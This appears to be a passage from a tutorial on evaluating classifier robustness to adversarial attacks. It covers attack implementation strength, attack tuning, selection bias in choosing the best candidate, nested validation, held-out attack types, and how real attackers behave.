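Even a well-known attack can be weak in a particular implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on image networks, allowing each a combined total of 2,000 network runs and gradient computations per image. It then built a hypothetical best attack from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image, and plotted robust accuracy under this best attack against the size of change allowed. An implementation scores 100% if its own curve is equally low, and 0% if it finds no successful changes within the plotted range.

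On CIFAR-10, with the limit on the sum of absolute changes, AutoPGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' code and about 26% in ART, a popular library. ART started each search from five random points instead of one, which used up the permitted computations before the attack could try smaller changes. On ImageNet, with the limit on the sum of squared changes, the inventors' code did worse, scoring 36.2% against 95.9% for another library that used a different loss function by default.

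No implementation scored 100%, and a future attack may well find smaller changes than the best of these 102. Cinà and colleagues tested only attacks on images, so their ranking may not apply to malware. Still, their results are a good reason to compute S with at least two implementations and to use the same ones for every candidate.

### Tuning the attack

An attack also has hyperparameters, such as the step size. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) tuned them separately for each network they tested. Their attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so one run shows robust accuracy at every budget. They combined three loss functions with four ways of choosing the steps, giving 12 versions of the attack.

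For each version and network, they tried 32 sets of hyperparameters. They spread the first eight widely, then used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the other 24. The best set was the one with the smallest median change. They tuned the attack on 4,096 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet, and tested it on a separate 1,000 from each.

The 12 networks came from a public benchmark of robust models. The highest-ranked version of the attack reduced robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than the default settings did, with an average of 2.6. Mura and colleagues report that their attack beat AutoPGD on all but two networks, but for CIFAR-10 this counts the best of three versions on the test images. The highest-ranked version alone beat the better AutoPGD variant on seven networks, tied on one and lost on four.

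The nine CIFAR-10 networks ranked in the same order under the default attack, the tuned attack and AutoPGD. For networks like these, which had already withstood strong attacks, a default attack makes S a few points too high but may still identify the most secure candidate. Thermometer encoding shows that it may fail to do so when candidates differ in how well they hide their gradients.

Tuning one version of the attack took about 263 seconds for a batch of 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run. At that speed, tuning all 12 versions for 9 candidates in 5 folds would take about 39 hours. The designer can avoid most of this, because a stronger attack can only lower S, as long as the designer counts a sample as detected only if every attack so far has failed on it:

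1. Attack every candidate with the default settings.
2. Tune the attack against the candidate with the highest A + λS, and lower its S accordingly.
3. If another candidate now has the highest total, do the same for that one.
4. Stop when the leader has already faced the tuned attack.

Suppose three candidates have the same A, and S values of 0.80, 0.62 and 0.55 under the default attack. Tuning the attack against the first lowers its S to 0.30, so the second now has the highest S. Tuning the attack against the second lowers its S only to 0.58. The third can't exceed that, because a tuned attack would leave its S at 0.55 or less. Small differences in S could still be due to sampling error.

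### Why the winner's score is too high

Even with a perfect attack, the chosen candidate's S is usually too high. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true detection rate of 70% at some budget, and the designer measures each on 1,000 malicious samples. The standard error of each measurement is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.4 percentage points. Some candidates will score above 70% by luck and others below, and the designer picks the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will look about 2.7 points better than it is.

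In practice the candidates share the same validation samples. If these happen to be unusually easy to detect, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any one candidate to win. With a correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' errors, the bias is half as large:

| Number of candidates | Average bias, independent errors | Average bias, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
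| 5 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |

With only 200 malicious samples, the bias for 20 candidates with independent errors would be about 6 percentage points. The bias is smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because that candidate would be chosen even without a lucky error.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that some common ways of evaluating classifiers suffer from selection bias. They argue that the variance of the selection criterion matters at least as much as its bias, because when a criterion varies a lot from sample to sample, the designer may choose hyperparameters that score well by chance. Their experiments used cross-validation on ordinary data, but they say the finding applies to any criterion that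 a designer optimises on a limited sample, and A + λS is such a criterion.

The bias can also make a comparison unfair. If a designer reports the best of 20 tuned classifiers next to one untuned classifier, both measured on the validation data, the tuned one may appear almost three points better even when tuning made no real improvement. But the bias can be small, as Rice and colleagues found when they checked their choice of stopping epoch on separate images.

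### Nested validation and the final test

To measure performance without this bias, the designer needs samples that played no part in the choice. Nested cross-validation provides them by repeating the whole selection inside each fold:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run the complete validation loop on the other four, with its own inner folds and attacks, and choose the setting with the largest A + λS.
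3. Train a classifier with this setting on all four folds.
4. Attack this classifier on the outer fold and record A and S.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the results.

Step 2 has to include every choice that depends on the data, just as the ordinary loop has to include feature selection. This includes the choice of λ if the designer changes it after seeing results. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that resampling can't measure the effect of a choice left out of this step.

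With nine candidates and five inner folds, nested validation trains 225 classifiers for the selection and 5 for the outer tests, compared with 45 in an ordinary validation loop. The average over the outer tests describes the selection procedure rather than a single classifier, since each outer fold may lead to a different setting. If the five chosen settings differ widely, there is probably too little data to tell the candidates apart.

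When nested validation would take too long, the designer can set aside one final test set at the start. Its samples should come from trusted sources and, where possible, be newer than the training data. The designer tests the chosen classifier on this set once, using an attack computed for that classifier. With 1,000 malicious samples and a detection rate of 70%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 percentage points on either side.

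Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a test set. If the designer sees the result and changes the classifier, the old attack no longer counts as a final test, because a new attacker would adapt to the change. The old test samples also become validation samples.

Tuning the attack on the final test set does less harm than tuning the classifier on it. If the classifier misclassifies an altered sample, that failure is real regardless of how the designer found the sample. A stronger attack therefore gives a more accurate estimate of security on the test samples, although it may work slightly less well on new ones.

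### Attacks that played no part in tuning

A fresh test set doesn't reveal a weakness to a kind of attack that the designer never simulated. To estimate this risk, the designer can leave out one kind of attack at a time, choose the setting using the others, and test it on the one left out. The table shows invented detection rates for two spam filters, U and V, with the same clean accuracy:

| Attack | U | V |
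|---|---|---|
| Inserting harmless words | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Disguising typical spam words | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Sending the text as an image | 0.20 | 0.55 |

If the designer leaves out the image attack, U has the higher average, 0.775 against 0.69. But U catches only 20% of the image spam, while V catches 55%. If the designer leaves out either of the other attacks, V has the higher average and does 7 to 10 points worse than U on the attack left out. The designer therefore can't learn much from the two text attacks about how the filters handle images, and shouldn't rely on U if they expect spammers to invent an equally new attack.

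Results also depend on how much the new attack differs from the one used to choose or train the classifier. The features that Zhang and colleagues chose using perfect-knowledge attacks also helped against limited-knowledge ones, but both attackers made the same kinds of changes. By contrast, a network with thermometer encoding, trained on seven-step attacks, lost 50 points of accuracy against an attack that used a better gradient under the same limit. The Android detector that McFadden and colleagues trained against an older attack also did badly against their new one. Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that training only against attacks that limit the largest pixel change gives little protection against attacks with another kind of limit.

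### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and universities, summed up their view in 2023 as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same work and finds the argument especially strong for intrusion detection, because outsiders can't see the detector's gradients or easily query it, and many features of network traffic depend on one another. Simple changes made without knowledge of the detector are more practical.

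Published lists of real attacks can also exaggerate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from ATLAS, a public catalogue from the research organisation MITRE. In some categories, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, or academics carried it out without malice and it is unclear who else would.

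This evidence supports a smaller λ for gradient attacks, but it is limited because a company may never notice a successful attack, and an attacker has no reason to explain how it worked. Gradients also only speed up the search for weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the most successful and repeats the process. Given enough attempts, such an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses without a gradient.

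Real attacks are in some ways more dangerous than simulated ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers usually have limited access and must get past a whole system rather than one classifier, but they don't have to keep their changes too small to notice. A spammer can rewrite an entire email, and a classifier tuned to resist ten changed words may offer no protection against that.

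The designer can include a few simple attacks alongside the gradient attack, such as disguising code with a commercial tool or copying tricks from known malware. If the same setting scores best under both kinds of attack, it matters less which kind real attackers use. Otherwise, the designer has to judge how likely each kind is, and should report both scores.

### Questions to ask about a reported result

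- What could the simulated attacker know and change, and could a real attacker make those changes?
- Did the researchers compute a new attack for each classifier, with the same number of steps and the same amount of tuning?
- Did the attack take account of every part of the system, including preprocessing, randomness and separate attack detectors?
- Does performance keep falling as the budget grows, and does an unlimited attack succeed? If not, is there a good reason?
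- Did a transferred, random or one-step attack ever beat the main one?
- How many settings did the researchers compare, and did they report the winner's score on samples that played no part in choosing it?
- Is the improvement larger than the sampling error for that number of malicious samples?
- Did all the classifiers have the same false-positive rate?
- Did the researchers also show which of the same candidates ordinary validation would have chosen, and how well that one withstood the attack?
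- Did they test the winner against an attack that they had not used for training or tuning?
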